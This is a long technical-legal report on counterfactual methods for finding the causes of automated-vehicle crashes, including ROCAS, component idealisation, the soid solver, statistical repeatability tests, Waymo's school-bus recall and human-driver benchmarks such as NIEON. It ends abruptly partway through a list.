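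Removing objects from a scene one at a time can fail to show which ones affect a car. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes two objects that each make the car stop, so removing one of them changes nothing. Its method instead starts with an empty scene and adds one object at a time. This identifies both objects, but it would miss two objects that affect the car only in combination.

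The test also fails when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose a taxi is turning out of a side street as the automated car hits the pedestrian. The taxi driver hasn't seen her and would have hit her a second later, but the noise of the crash makes him stop. If the automated car had braked properly, the taxi would have injured her instead. Under the but-for test, the automated car's failure to brake properly therefore doesn't count as a cause of her injury, even though that car hit her.

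The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" in 2005 that deals with such cases, and Halpern revised it in 2015. In the revised version, X may be one variable or a group of them, and X = x is an actual cause of Y = 1 if:

- X = x and Y = 1 both happened;
- for some x′ and some set W of other variables, Y(X ← x′, W ← w) = 0, where w stands for the values that W actually had;
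- no smaller part of X meets the second condition.

The important addition is W, a set of other facts that the expert may hold as they really were while changing X. In the taxi example, she holds fixed the fact that the taxi did not hit the pedestrian. If the automated car now brakes properly, nobody hits the pedestrian, so the car's failure to brake was an actual cause. The taxi driver's inattention was not an actual cause, because the automated car hits the pedestrian whatever the driver does.

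With the broken brakes, X is the pair of faults. Correcting both prevents the collision, but correcting only one doesn't, so the pair is the cause and each fault is part of it. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a "degree of responsibility", which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause that includes the fault, so each fault here has a degree of one half.

The definition doesn't tell the expert which variables to include, and that choice can change the answer. Suppose she adds a variable for whether the brakes received a command and failed to respond. It is false in this crash, because the network sent no command. If she holds it false and makes the network send a command, the brakes work and the car stops. The missing command is now a cause by itself, and the broken brakes are not part of any cause. Both models describe the same crash, so opposing experts could apply the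 same definition and disagree. However, the model with the extra variable relies on broken brakes responding to a command, which an expert might struggle to defend in front of a jury.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the collision with everything else removed, and so were obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone didn't prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together did. An investigator can therefore know how to reproduce a crash without knowing how to prevent it.

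Testing combinations of obstacles takes many simulated drives. In scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles, testing combinations in order of size took about 160 to 3,200 drives, depending on the track and the number of obstacles. A search that first tried the obstacles most likely to be the cause took about 50 to 2,300.

### ROCAS and the red truck

Feng and colleagues' ROCAS method uses counterfactual tests to look for a cause both outside the car and inside its software. In the roundabout example at the start of this report, a red truck raised a network's braking estimate above the threshold of 0.1, and the car stopped. ROCAS divides the investigation into four phases.

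They begin by replaying the accident in a simulator, using the logged positions of the car and of everything around it.

The researchers then change the surroundings but not the software. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most promising candidates, searches for small changes that prevent the accident. It prioritizes objects close to the car and in front of it. Removing the truck prevented the stop, which gave the researchers two similar runs, one with the stop and one without.

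The third phase compares the messages that the car's modules sent each other in those two runs. It scores each pair from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The program looks for sudden jumps in the scores and works backwards from the control commands to the module whose output changed first. In the roundabout, this was the perception module.

Finally, they put the truck back and change only that module's settings. Raising the threshold to 0.5 let the car drive through. The search favours changes that leave the car's earlier driving unchanged, since otherwise it could prevent any accident by keeping the car parked.

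Feng and colleagues tried this on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, involving Baidu's Apollo and the LAV system. The causes were already known from earlier research. ROCAS identified a faulty setting for ten of the types, which account for 137 of the accidents. In one of these types, with 37 accidents, Apollo treated a slowly moving car as stationary. In one example, the car was moving at 0.98 metres per second, just below Apollo's cut-off of 0.99 for a stationary object. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 prevented the collision.

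ROCAS found no faulty setting for the other two types of crash. In one, other vehicles hit the automated car from the side or from behind. In the other, the car had no possible route to its destination and drove into a kerb or vegetation. The researchers attributed both to missing features, which a search through existing settings can't identify.

The third phase compares messages, which cuts the number of Apollo settings to search by about 86% on average. Without this comparison, the researchers found no faulty setting within 12 hours.

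The last phase of ROCAS can identify only a setting as the cause, because ROCAS doesn't alter the network's weights. It also doesn't establish the right value for that setting. Feng and colleagues give the corrected threshold for the roundabout case as 0.5 in their description and 0.2 in their results table.

### Swapping in a perfect component

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) changes whole components instead of settings. Deleting a component would stop the car from working, so the method replaces it with an ideal version. The simulator already has the position of everything in the scene, so it can supply each object's true position in place of the perception module's estimate, and its true future path in place of the prediction module's. It can also supply the car's exact location, and move the car exactly along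 its planned path as a perfect control module would.

Nobody has a perfect planner to substitute for the real one, so Wan and colleagues test planning by elimination. They replace all the other components with idealised versions, and if the car still crashes, they attribute the crash to planning. Otherwise, they restore the original components and idealise one at a time until the crash disappears. For example, if correcting perception alone prevents the crash, perception was the cause. They then search for the last moment at which a correct output from that component would still have prevented the crash.

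The method identified the right component and message for all eight real Apollo bugs tested, taking 2 to 17 minutes for each. But seven of the eight bugs were in planning, so a program that always answered "planning" would have identified the right component for seven of them. The researchers also planted faults in all five components, which is a better test. The method found the right component every time and missed the right message for only one fault, in the control module. The researchers think random differences between runs may explain the miss.

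The method has two weaknesses in a crash investigation. If perception and control each fail badly enough to cause the crash on their own, idealising only one of them won't prevent it, and the one-at-a-time search finds no cause. The method would also attribute an unavoidable crash to the planner, because the crash would still happen with every other component idealised.

An ideal perception module can also make the test misidentify the cause. Suppose the pedestrian runs out from behind a parked van, where no camera could have seen her. The ideal module is given her position anyway, so the simulated car slows down and avoids her. The test would then attribute the crash to perception, although the real module did as well as its sensors allowed. A fairer replacement would use only what a good detector could have inferred from the recorded images.

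### Causes from a recording alone

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that looks for the cause of a crash in a recording, without running anything again. The program first discards the parts of the recording unrelated to the crash. For each remaining moment, it compares the car's predictions of what other road users would do with what they did later in the recording. If the car had classed the other vehicle as unimportant, or had predicted the wrong path for it, the program reports a prediction error. If the prediction was right but the planned speed would still have led to a collision, it reports a planning error. If the plan was safe but the car didn't follow it, it reports a loss of control.

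In one example, the car decided to overtake at a junction because it had wrongly predicted another vehicle's path. By the time it predicted the path correctly, it was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres from the other vehicle. It decided to give way, but too late to avoid a collision.

The program found causal events in 103 of 110 simulated Apollo crashes. It found 264 in all, or about 2.6 per crash, and listed loss of control in all 103 because every crash happened in rain or snow. Sun and colleagues also planted known faults in Apollo and recorded 1,206 more crashes. The program normally treated the longest-lasting error as the main cause, and it correctly identified the main cause in 96% of the crashes from prediction faults and 86% of those from planning faults.

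This approach suits an investigator who has good logs but no working copy of the software. Its weakness is that the investigator doesn't change anything to see whether the crash still happens. An error before a crash may have made no difference to it, and a long error may matter less than a short one at the wrong moment. I would treat the results as a list of possible causes to test.

More recent tools use large language models to list the sections of code most likely to be at fault. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, use one to identify the faulty module from a recording, then compare what its code does with what the design documents say it should do. For real Apollo bugs, the right section of code was among the top five candidates 77.8% of the time. This could help a claimant who argues that the software departed from its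 intended design. But where the documents are incomplete, the language model infers the likely intention itself, and that inference is poor evidence of what the engineers intended.

*Bug2Scenario* (2026) treats the language model's explanation of a failure as a hypothesis to check with actual runs, because the model may fit its account to the fault it was told to explain.

*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual test by starting with a safe scene and making it dangerous. The program picks the road user whose caution seems to be preventing a collision, such as a driver waiting at a junction. It then steers that road user towards the automated car's path and shortens the gap between their arrival times, while everyone else reacts. Over 8 to 10 seconds, this produced collisions in 22.7% of cases, against 12.3% for the rival method the researchers treat as strongest.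 Another rival reached 15.3%, but with less realistic movements.

CounterScene is useful for generating tests, but it doesn't explain a past crash. It chooses the "causal" road user with a formula based on speeds, distances and arrival times, rather than by changing each road user's behaviour in turn. This choice affects how many collisions the program produces. With the rest of the program unchanged, choosing the road user by time to collision produced fewer collisions than choosing one at random.

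### Preventing the crash does not prove a defect

A crash usually has a great many but-for causes. In the invented crash, where the car braked two seconds after the pedestrian stepped out, any of these changes would have prevented the collision:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The network brakes after 1 second | The car stops about 9 m short |
| The car is travelling at 45 km/h instead of 50 | The car stops just short |
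| The pedestrian steps out 0.4 seconds earlier | The car stops just short |
| The car sets off a minute later | The two never meet |

Nobody would call the car's departure time a defect, but its speed might be one if a careful driver would have slowed down on that street. The simulation does not distinguish among the four changes, so the expert needs a reason from outside it to single one out. For a defect claim, the change should correct something the manufacturer controlled, and the corrected value should be one that some standard required. In Feng and colleagues' example, speeding up a slow-moving car from 0.98 to 1.2 metres per second also prevented the collision, but its driver had done nothing wrong.

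In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) try to narrow the list of possible causes by measuring how large each change has to be. In one simulated crash, removing any one of five obstacles prevented the collision, so all five had a responsibility of 1. The researchers then moved obstacles instead of removing them, and gave higher scores to those that needed only a small move. The scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three highest belonged to the obstacles that were enough to reproduce the crash by themselves.

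This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate first, but a small change is not necessarily one that anyone should have made. In the table above, the pedestrian stepping out 0.4 seconds earlier is a smaller change than the network braking one second earlier.

A change can prevent the simulated crash by chance. New software might take a bend slightly more slowly and arrive after the pedestrian has crossed, without being any better at detecting her. The expert should check that the car drives as before until the pedestrian appears. The expert should also test changes that should not matter, such as removing a parked car on the far side of the street. If one in five of those also prevents the collision, the main result is much weaker evidence of what caused the crash.

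Even a real correction can cause harm in other situations. In another of Feng and colleagues' cases, the car stopped for a traffic light that it should have ignored, and the fix was to raise the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. If the network gave a real red light a score of 0.6 in fog, the corrected car would drive through it. In a third case, the car would not pass between two stopped vehicles although there was room. The fix cut the required sideways clearance from 0.6 metres to 0.2, which leaves less space if somebody opens a door. Wan and colleagues traced a similar stop to the same setting, so the diagnosis is probably right, but the smaller clearance may still be unsafe.

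Feng and colleagues checked for side effects by running their corrected settings on 200 further cases, and each correction improved the car's journey completion rate. But they made those cases by slightly altering the original accidents, so the check would probably not reveal whether a correction had made the car start ignoring real red lights.

### What can be changed in an end-to-end network?

The strongest of these methods depend on modules that pass readable messages to one another. Feng and colleagues say that with an end-to-end system, ROCAS can identify only the object that triggered the accident. An investigator can still change the network's inputs, internal activity, training data or software version.

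The most straightforward test is to change the inputs. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed objects one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and measured how the plan of a neural network called PlanT 2.0 changed. They compared the results with the network's attention weights, which control how much information it takes from each object and which researchers often use to explain its decisions. The weights identified the objects that affected the plan fairly well on simple single-lane roads, but less reliably at junctions and on multi-lane roads. Some objects that changed the driving had low weights, while others with high weights had little or no effect. An expert who shows a court the network's attention weights has therefore not shown what caused its decision.

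The study also shows why such tests need a measure of background noise. PlanT's output changed when the researchers listed the same objects in a different order. They therefore counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second, or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. In the invented crash, 2 metres per second is a seventh of the car's speed.

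PlanT receives a list of objects, so removing one is easy. With a network that receives camera images, the expert has to edit the pedestrian out of each image without leaving traces that might affect the result. If the network's output is the same with and without her, it was not responding to her. The expert can then brighten her coat or remove the glare until the network brakes. This can show that dark clothing contributed to the failure, but it doesn't show which part of the network or its training caused it.

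Changing the network's internal activity could narrow down the cause. The expert runs the network on the original images and on the version with the bright coat, then copies one layer's activity from the second run into the first. If the car now brakes, the information missing from the original run is present at that layer. But the copied activity may put the network into a state that never occurs in real driving. As with the edited features in Gagvani and colleagues' experiments, the result is better as a clue than as proof. The test also gives the claimant little to propose as a safer design, because no engineer could have made that change in advance for every pedestrian.

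Changing the training data comes closer to testing what the manufacturer decided. The expert could add night-time images of pedestrians, retrain the network and replay the crash. She would need to train several networks, because training involves random choices and a second network trained on the original data might also have braked in time. Suppose three of ten networks trained on the original data stop for the pedestrian, and nine of ten trained on the expanded data do. That would be good evidence that the missing images made such a failure more likely, but weaker evidence about the network in the car, since three networks stopped without the extra images. The test would also be very expensive, and a claimant would need the company's data and training software to run it.

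Running another version of the software takes much less work. If last year's release brakes in time on the same images, the company already had a controller that could handle the situation and replaced it with one that couldn't. A later release that brakes in time is weaker evidence, because the company may have trained it on this crash. In either case, the two versions may differ in millions of weights, so the test shows that the choice of version mattered but doesn't identify what was wrong with the one in the car.

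Some end-to-end networks still produce an intermediate list of objects, and an expert could correct that list much as Wan and colleagues do. The result would be harder to interpret than in a modular system, because the later layers learned to work with the network's own imperfect lists and may behave oddly when given a perfect one.

The expert can avoid most of these difficulties by treating the whole network as one component. She keeps the car, the road and the pedestrian the same, but replaces the network with a controller that brakes one second after the pedestrian steps out. If the collision no longer happens, she has shown that the network's late braking caused it, without knowing why the network braked late. She then has to justify her choice of a one-second delay.

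## Was it a one-off or a repeatable failure?

Replacing the network with a controller that brakes after one second can show that late braking caused the collision, but not whether the network usually brakes late for pedestrians at night or did so once because of an unlucky pattern of light on one coat. If the network fails in most situations that resemble the crash, the fault is probably in the design, and the company could have found it by testing. If it fails only in the exact conditions of that night, the company can argue that every trained controller has a few such failures and that no reasonable amount of testing would have found this one.

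### A hundred variations on one crash

Suppose the expert runs 100 variants of the invented crash. In each one, she randomly sets the pedestrian's speed when stepping out (0.8 to 2 metres per second), the street lighting (half to twice the recorded level), and the pedestrian's distance ahead of the car (30 to 45 metres).

The investigator has to decide before the runs what counts as a failure. It is better to count every run in which the controller takes more than one second to brake than to count collisions, because a collision also depends on how far away the pedestrian is. A car that starts braking two seconds after the pedestrian steps out travels 28 metres before braking and 12.25 metres while braking, so it needs 40.25 metres to stop. It hits a pedestrian who is 35 metres ahead and misses one who is 42 metres ahead, although the controller was equally late both times. A car that starts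 braking after exactly one second needs 26.25 metres, so it would stop in time in all 100 variants.

| Late braking in 100 runs | Failure rates consistent with this at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 80 | About 71% to 87% |
| 2 | About 0.2% to 7% |
| 0 | Up to about 3% |

The last figure comes from the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent runs, which is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ if the true failure rate is p. That chance drops to 5% when p is 2.95%, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure put the rate below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the expert would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

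If 80 of the 100 runs fail, the company could hardly call the crash a freak event. If none fail, the next step depends on the unchanged replay. If the network still brakes late in that replay, the failure is real but very narrow. If it doesn't, the expert should look again at the camera, the computer and the timing. She shouldn't add the original crash to the 100 runs, since people are studying it precisely because the car failed.

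Two failures in 100 runs are harder to interpret, but the conditions in which they occurred can help. Suppose both came in the darkest tenth of the lighting range, which contained ten of the variants. The failure rate there might be 20%, which the overall average of 2% would hide. But anyone who divides the results in enough ways will find a cluster by chance, so the expert should run a fresh set of variants in the dark before relying on that pattern.

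The percentages in the table allow only for random variation between runs, not for an error that all 100 runs share, such as the network detecting pedestrians poorly in rendered images. To check for this, the expert could render some real encounters in which the same software braked promptly and see whether it still brakes promptly in simulation.

### Who chooses the range?

The choice of test variants can affect the collision rate as much as the controller does. For example, a controller that always brakes exactly two seconds after a pedestrian steps out can have three different collision rates, all correct, depending on how far ahead the simulation places her. If a claimant's expert places her 27 to 40 metres ahead, the car hits her in every run. With a range of 30 to 45 metres, it hits her in about 68% of runs. If a company's expert chooses 30 to 90 metres, it hits her in 17%.

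Counting late braking removes this effect of distance, but lighting causes the same problem. If the network brakes late only at night, and the claimant's variants are all set at night while half of the company's are set in daylight, the company's failure rate will be half the claimant's.

A sensible range depends on what the expert is testing. To test her explanation of this crash, she should vary each quantity only as far as the evidence leaves it uncertain, perhaps a metre either way for the pedestrian's position. To test the design, she should cover the conditions the company meant the car to handle, in roughly the proportions they occur. She should fix the ranges before the first run and report how the failure rate changes across them. Each side could also run its tests on the other side's range.

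### Rare failures that are still defects

A controller that brakes late in 2% of such encounters could still be defective. Suppose a company's cars meet 50,000 pedestrians a year in similar conditions. They would brake late 1,000 times, and if one in a hundred of those late brakings injured somebody, there would be ten injuries a year. If a cheap change to the software would prevent most of them without causing much needless braking, a claimant would have a good case under the risk-utility test. She would not have a good case if the only remedy caused hundreds of rear-end collisions.

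The failure rate also affects whether the company should have known about the failure. If the controller failed in 2% of such tests, a company that ran 200 of them before release would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it failed in one in 100,000, the chance would have been 0.2%. A company might still have foreseen such a rare failure, for instance if an engineer had reported that the training data contained few people in dark clothing.

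A high failure rate doesn't by itself prove a defect. If the pedestrian ran out 7 metres ahead of the car in every variant, any controller would fail every time.

### Questioning the controller with logic

Testing random variants can miss failures that occur between them. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) describe a tool called soid in *'Put the Car on the Stand'* that covers every situation in a range at once. They model it on a lawyer's cross-examination, in which each question depends on the previous answer.

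In the main example, a self-driving car enters a junction without the right of way. Another car is signalling a right turn but drives straight on, and the two collide. The investigator takes the situation at the moment of decision from the self-driving car's log and writes it as a list of equations, such as "the other car's position is 1.376" and "its signal is right". She then loosens some of them, for example by letting the position be anything from 1.0 to 1.5.

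The tool next works through the car's code using symbols instead of numbers. Wherever the code branches, it follows every branch that some input in the range could reach. This produces a logical formula, Π, that connects the inputs to the car's decisions. Let φ stand for the loosened conditions, F for the exact facts of the real event, and β for a decision such as "the car moves". A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, then answers one of two questions:

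- Would the car always have done β? It would if (φ and not F and Π) implies β for every possible input.
- Might the car have done β? It might if at least one input makes φ, not F, Π and β all true.

The "not F" excludes the real event, so what the car did on the day can't settle a question about what else it might have done. If the car would not always have done β, the solver gives a situation in which it does something else, and if it might have done β, one in which it does. The investigator can use either example to frame her next question.

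Judson and colleagues use such questions to separate three kinds of car that behave identically in the crash. A reasonable car moves because it believes the other one is turning. An impatient car moves whatever the risk. A crash-seeking car moves because it sees a chance to collide, perhaps for insurance fraud. Two questions are enough to tell them apart:

| Car | Might it have waited if the other car's signal had been different? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
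|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Crash-seeking | No | Yes, to lure the other car into its path |

To test the tool, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train three controllers in a simulated toy town. The controllers shared the same code but had different rewards: the first penalized crashes heavily, the second rewarded only speed, and the third rewarded crashes. The tool's answers distinguished all three, even though the second question in the experiment was looser than the one in the table. It let the other car's position and signal both vary, so the reasonable car also waited in some situations, presumably those with a different signal.

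On a workstation, the tool took about 4 seconds to confirm what a car had done and about 8 seconds to check all three settings of the signal. Checking a continuous range of positions took 2 to 5 minutes, because the code could then follow 19 paths instead of 3. Adding a third car that didn't affect the decision roughly doubled the time for the signal check, to about 17 seconds.

The method is still too slow for a modern driving network, because analyzing one continuous quantity took minutes and a camera image contains millions of values. The 2023 version also didn't handle deep neural networks or programs that use randomness. It assumes that the log is accurate and that the company has handed over the program that was in the car.

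The tool holds the surroundings fixed while the car decides, so it can establish that the car would have waited, but not that waiting would have prevented the collision. A single odd situation among billions is also enough for a yes to a "might" question, so a claimant would still need sampling to show that the failure was common. The solver is most useful for "would" questions. If it proves that the controller brakes throughout the range, the 3% bound falls to zero for that range, provided the formula describes the car correctly.

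Analysing the whole program can reveal errors that testing the trained part alone would miss. In a second test, a medical program fed pounds and inches into a calculation that expected kilograms and metres, but the trained part worked correctly on the numbers it received. A similar mistake in a car could make it brake late even if its network were good.

If the solver shows that nothing about the other car would have made this one wait, a product-liability claimant has good evidence that the company rewarded speed too much in training. She doesn't normally need to prove that the car was impatient or malicious, though recklessness can matter for punitive damages.

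### How much did the car's choices matter?

One of soid's developers also helped to create a method that relies on sampling. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, his doctoral thesis, measures how strongly a controller's choices favour a collision. He models the scene as a set of states, with a probability for each move from one state to another. For each state he calculates the lowest and highest chance of a collision that any acceptable controller could produce, P_min and P_max, and the chance P under the controller being investigated. Two numbers follow:

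agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

For example, if the chance of a collision is 10% with the most careful controller, 60% with the most dangerous, and 50% with this one, its agency is 0.5 and its intention quotient is 0.8. Low agency means the collision was about equally likely whatever the car did.

In his test case, a car hits a pedestrian near a parked truck that blocks its view, on a road made slippery by a puddle. The original event gave a quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, so it was inconclusive. He then varied where the puddle was, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck blocked the view. With 20 variants added to the original event, the average quotient passed his threshold of 0.75 and the average agency passed 0.5. The method therefore correctly found evidence that the car was trying to hit the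 pedestrian, which he had programmed it to do whenever it got the chance.

The result shows that several inconclusive events can together support a conclusion, but it doesn't measure how often the crash would recur. Each variant keeps the recorded movements of the car and the pedestrian, including the collision, and changes only the conditions around them. The choice of range matters here too. Cano Córdoba let the slipperiness vary from 1 to 4 around an original value of 2.5, and describes his thresholds as "reasonable arbitrary choices". He recommends that everyone involved agree on the thresholds beforehand.

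### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Real traffic also repeats situations, and neither side's expert chooses how they vary. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arms out, which is illegal.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation on 17 October, describes the first case to attract attention. On 22 September, a robotaxi in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA had only this report, but Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week, so the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

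The conclusion that this was not a one-off was right, but the 100 million miles were weaker evidence for it than they looked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December, traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August that reached most of the company's cars in mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that was waiting for a bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. If that account is complete, all of those 100 million miles were driven before the fault existed.

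Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these incidents. The cars and the rules about buses stayed the same, but the software changed and violations increased. This is the real-world equivalent of swapping one software version for another, and it gives good evidence that the release was responsible without anyone having to interpret the network's weights.

Waymo installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The Washington Times' *Waymo recalling software self driving cars amid federal probe* reports that the Austin school district alleged 19 illegal passings in a letter of 20 November. The two counts measure different things, because Waymo's covers only citations it attributed to this one behaviour.

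The violations continued after the fix. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* says the district reported five in November and one on 1 December. Some of the cars in the November cases may not yet have received the update, but the car in the December case must have. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) gives Austin's total as 20 in early January, and two more incidents followed that month.

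The first of those two had a different cause, at least in part. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus in Austin on 12 January. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

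Repeated incidents can therefore look alike without sharing a fault. US courts generally admit other incidents as proof of a defect only if they are substantially similar to the one in dispute. An expert using the Austin incidents to prove a software defect would first have to sort them by cause, and would probably leave this incident out. A claimant could still include it in a broader complaint that Waymo's cars rely too heavily on a remote assistant's answer.

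In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the period since then is much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the six school months after it, most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have halved. These numbers are invented; Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency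 has kept the total confidential. Even so, the fix would be hard to call adequate if dozens of cars still passed school buses after it.

According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and issue a ticket, and schools were closed for part of that time. The reply would be easier to assess with the number of stopped buses the cars met. If they met 3,000 and passed none illegally, the failure rate would probably be below one in a thousand.

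## What should the controller's behaviour be compared with?

In the 100 variants described above, the expert counted a run as a failure if the controller took more than one second to brake. She has to justify that limit because it can decide the case. In the invented crash, the controller took two seconds, and a driver who brakes within about 1.6 seconds of the pedestrian stepping out stops in time. The controller would therefore meet a two-second standard but fail a 1.5-second one, and meeting the 1.5-second standard would have prevented the collision.

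The expert could compare the controller with an average human driver, an attentive one, a careful and competent one, a rival company's car, or a later version of the same software. These comparisons can give different answers about the same crash.

### Average drivers, rival cars and later versions

Companies often compare their cars with the average human driver. Waymo describes its robotaxis as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Its research covers more than 220 million driverless miles and found 94% fewer crashes involving serious injuries or worse. But a crash rate doesn't specify what a driver would do in a given situation, so it can't replace the controller in a rerun of a single crash.

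An expert could instead estimate what share of ordinary drivers would have avoided the collision. Suppose that in the invented crash, 90 out of 100 drivers would have stopped for the pedestrian, and the other ten, who were looking at their phones, would have hit her. A controller that hits her every time does far worse than the average driver in that situation, even if its overall record is ten times better. The average is still a low standard for a single injury because it includes the drivers on their phones, and negligence law doesn't excuse a driver for texting because many others do it.

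A rival's car can show that a better response was technically possible. It is a poorer guide to what was required, because the best car on the market may be exceptional and a whole industry may share a weakness. Good comparisons are also hard to get. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could estimate safety performance only for Waymo, the one major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. To compare responses to the same crash, an expert would have to run the rival's software on the recorded event, but that software is usually secret and built for different sensors. Testing a rival's car on a track is more practical, and tests of rival cars came up in the Key Largo trial.

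A later version of the same software is easier to replay, but it shows only what the company managed to do later. That version may also be inadequate, as Waymo's school-bus fix may prove to be, so a controller could perform as well as the later version and still be defective.

### An attentive driver

In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo first compared the company's software with the drivers who had actually crashed. They reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a robotaxi service, and reran each one with the software in place of one driver at a time. The software replaced either the initiator, whose unexpected move led to the crash, or the responder, who had to react to that move.

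| Driver replaced | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Responder | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In all the unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks. If the original driver caused the crash by running a red light, any software that stops at red lights will avoid it. The researchers also had to reconstruct the crashes from police reports alone. And drivers in fatal crashes are a low standard for comparison, because many were drunk or otherwise impaired.

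The researchers therefore built a model of a driver who is non-impaired with eyes on the conflict, or NIEON for short. NIEON has a response time and then brakes or swerves. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains why the response time isn't a fixed number. In laboratory experiments, people respond to a clear signal such as a brake light. Response times from those experiments tend to be too long for sudden dangers on the road and too short for dangers that develop slowly. NIEON's clock starts when the driver first has reason to be surprised, and its response time depends on how long the surprising event takes to develop:

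response time = a + b × (time the event takes to develop)

The researchers fitted a and b to recordings of real drivers who were watching the road. For example, with invented values of 0.4 seconds for a and 0.6 for b, the driver responds in 0.7 seconds to a danger that develops over half a second, and in 2.2 seconds to one that develops over three seconds.

It can be hard to say when the surprise began. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that real traffic often gives researchers no clear moment to "start the clock". In the invented crash, one expert might start the clock when the pedestrian steps off the kerb, and another half a second earlier, when she turns towards the road.

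Waymo can also adjust how strict the model is. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that Waymo does this by changing the value of *a*, which is roughly like choosing a quicker or slower group of drivers. Waymo requires a faster response to pedestrians and cyclists than to vehicles. The model also simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, although a real driver has to choose without knowing the result. NIEON is a demanding standard in these respects.

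Kusano and colleagues say that NIEON represents "the definition of reasonable human behavior when driving". A claimant could quote that in support of her case if a Waymo did worse than NIEON in her crash. The company could reply that it compares total collisions and serious injuries across groups of similar situations, and that Kusano and colleagues thought it impractical to beat NIEON in every variation.

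In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues ran Waymo's software and NIEON in 16 conflicts from the Chandler reconstructions. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 10 collisions and 84% for NIEON. The difference of two collisions is small, but Waymo's software also had the lower injury risk in all 16 conflicts.

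The two studies' figures imply that Waymo's software prevented 32 collisions as the responder, 20 of them without needing an emergency manoeuvre. For example, it might have slowed early for a car waiting to turn. Most of its success therefore came from how it drove before any emergency. A comparison with NIEON leaves that out because NIEON, according to the second study, "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under test, including its speed.

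### The Reference Driver

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a more elaborate model, the Reference Driver or ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) describes it as a benchmark for a careful, competent human driver. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, published the research behind it in the journal *Nature Communications*. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience on which people act so as to keep surprise to a minimum. The model repeats four steps:

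1. It estimates where the other vehicle is from how large it looks and how fast it seems to grow, ignoring growth too slow for a person to notice.
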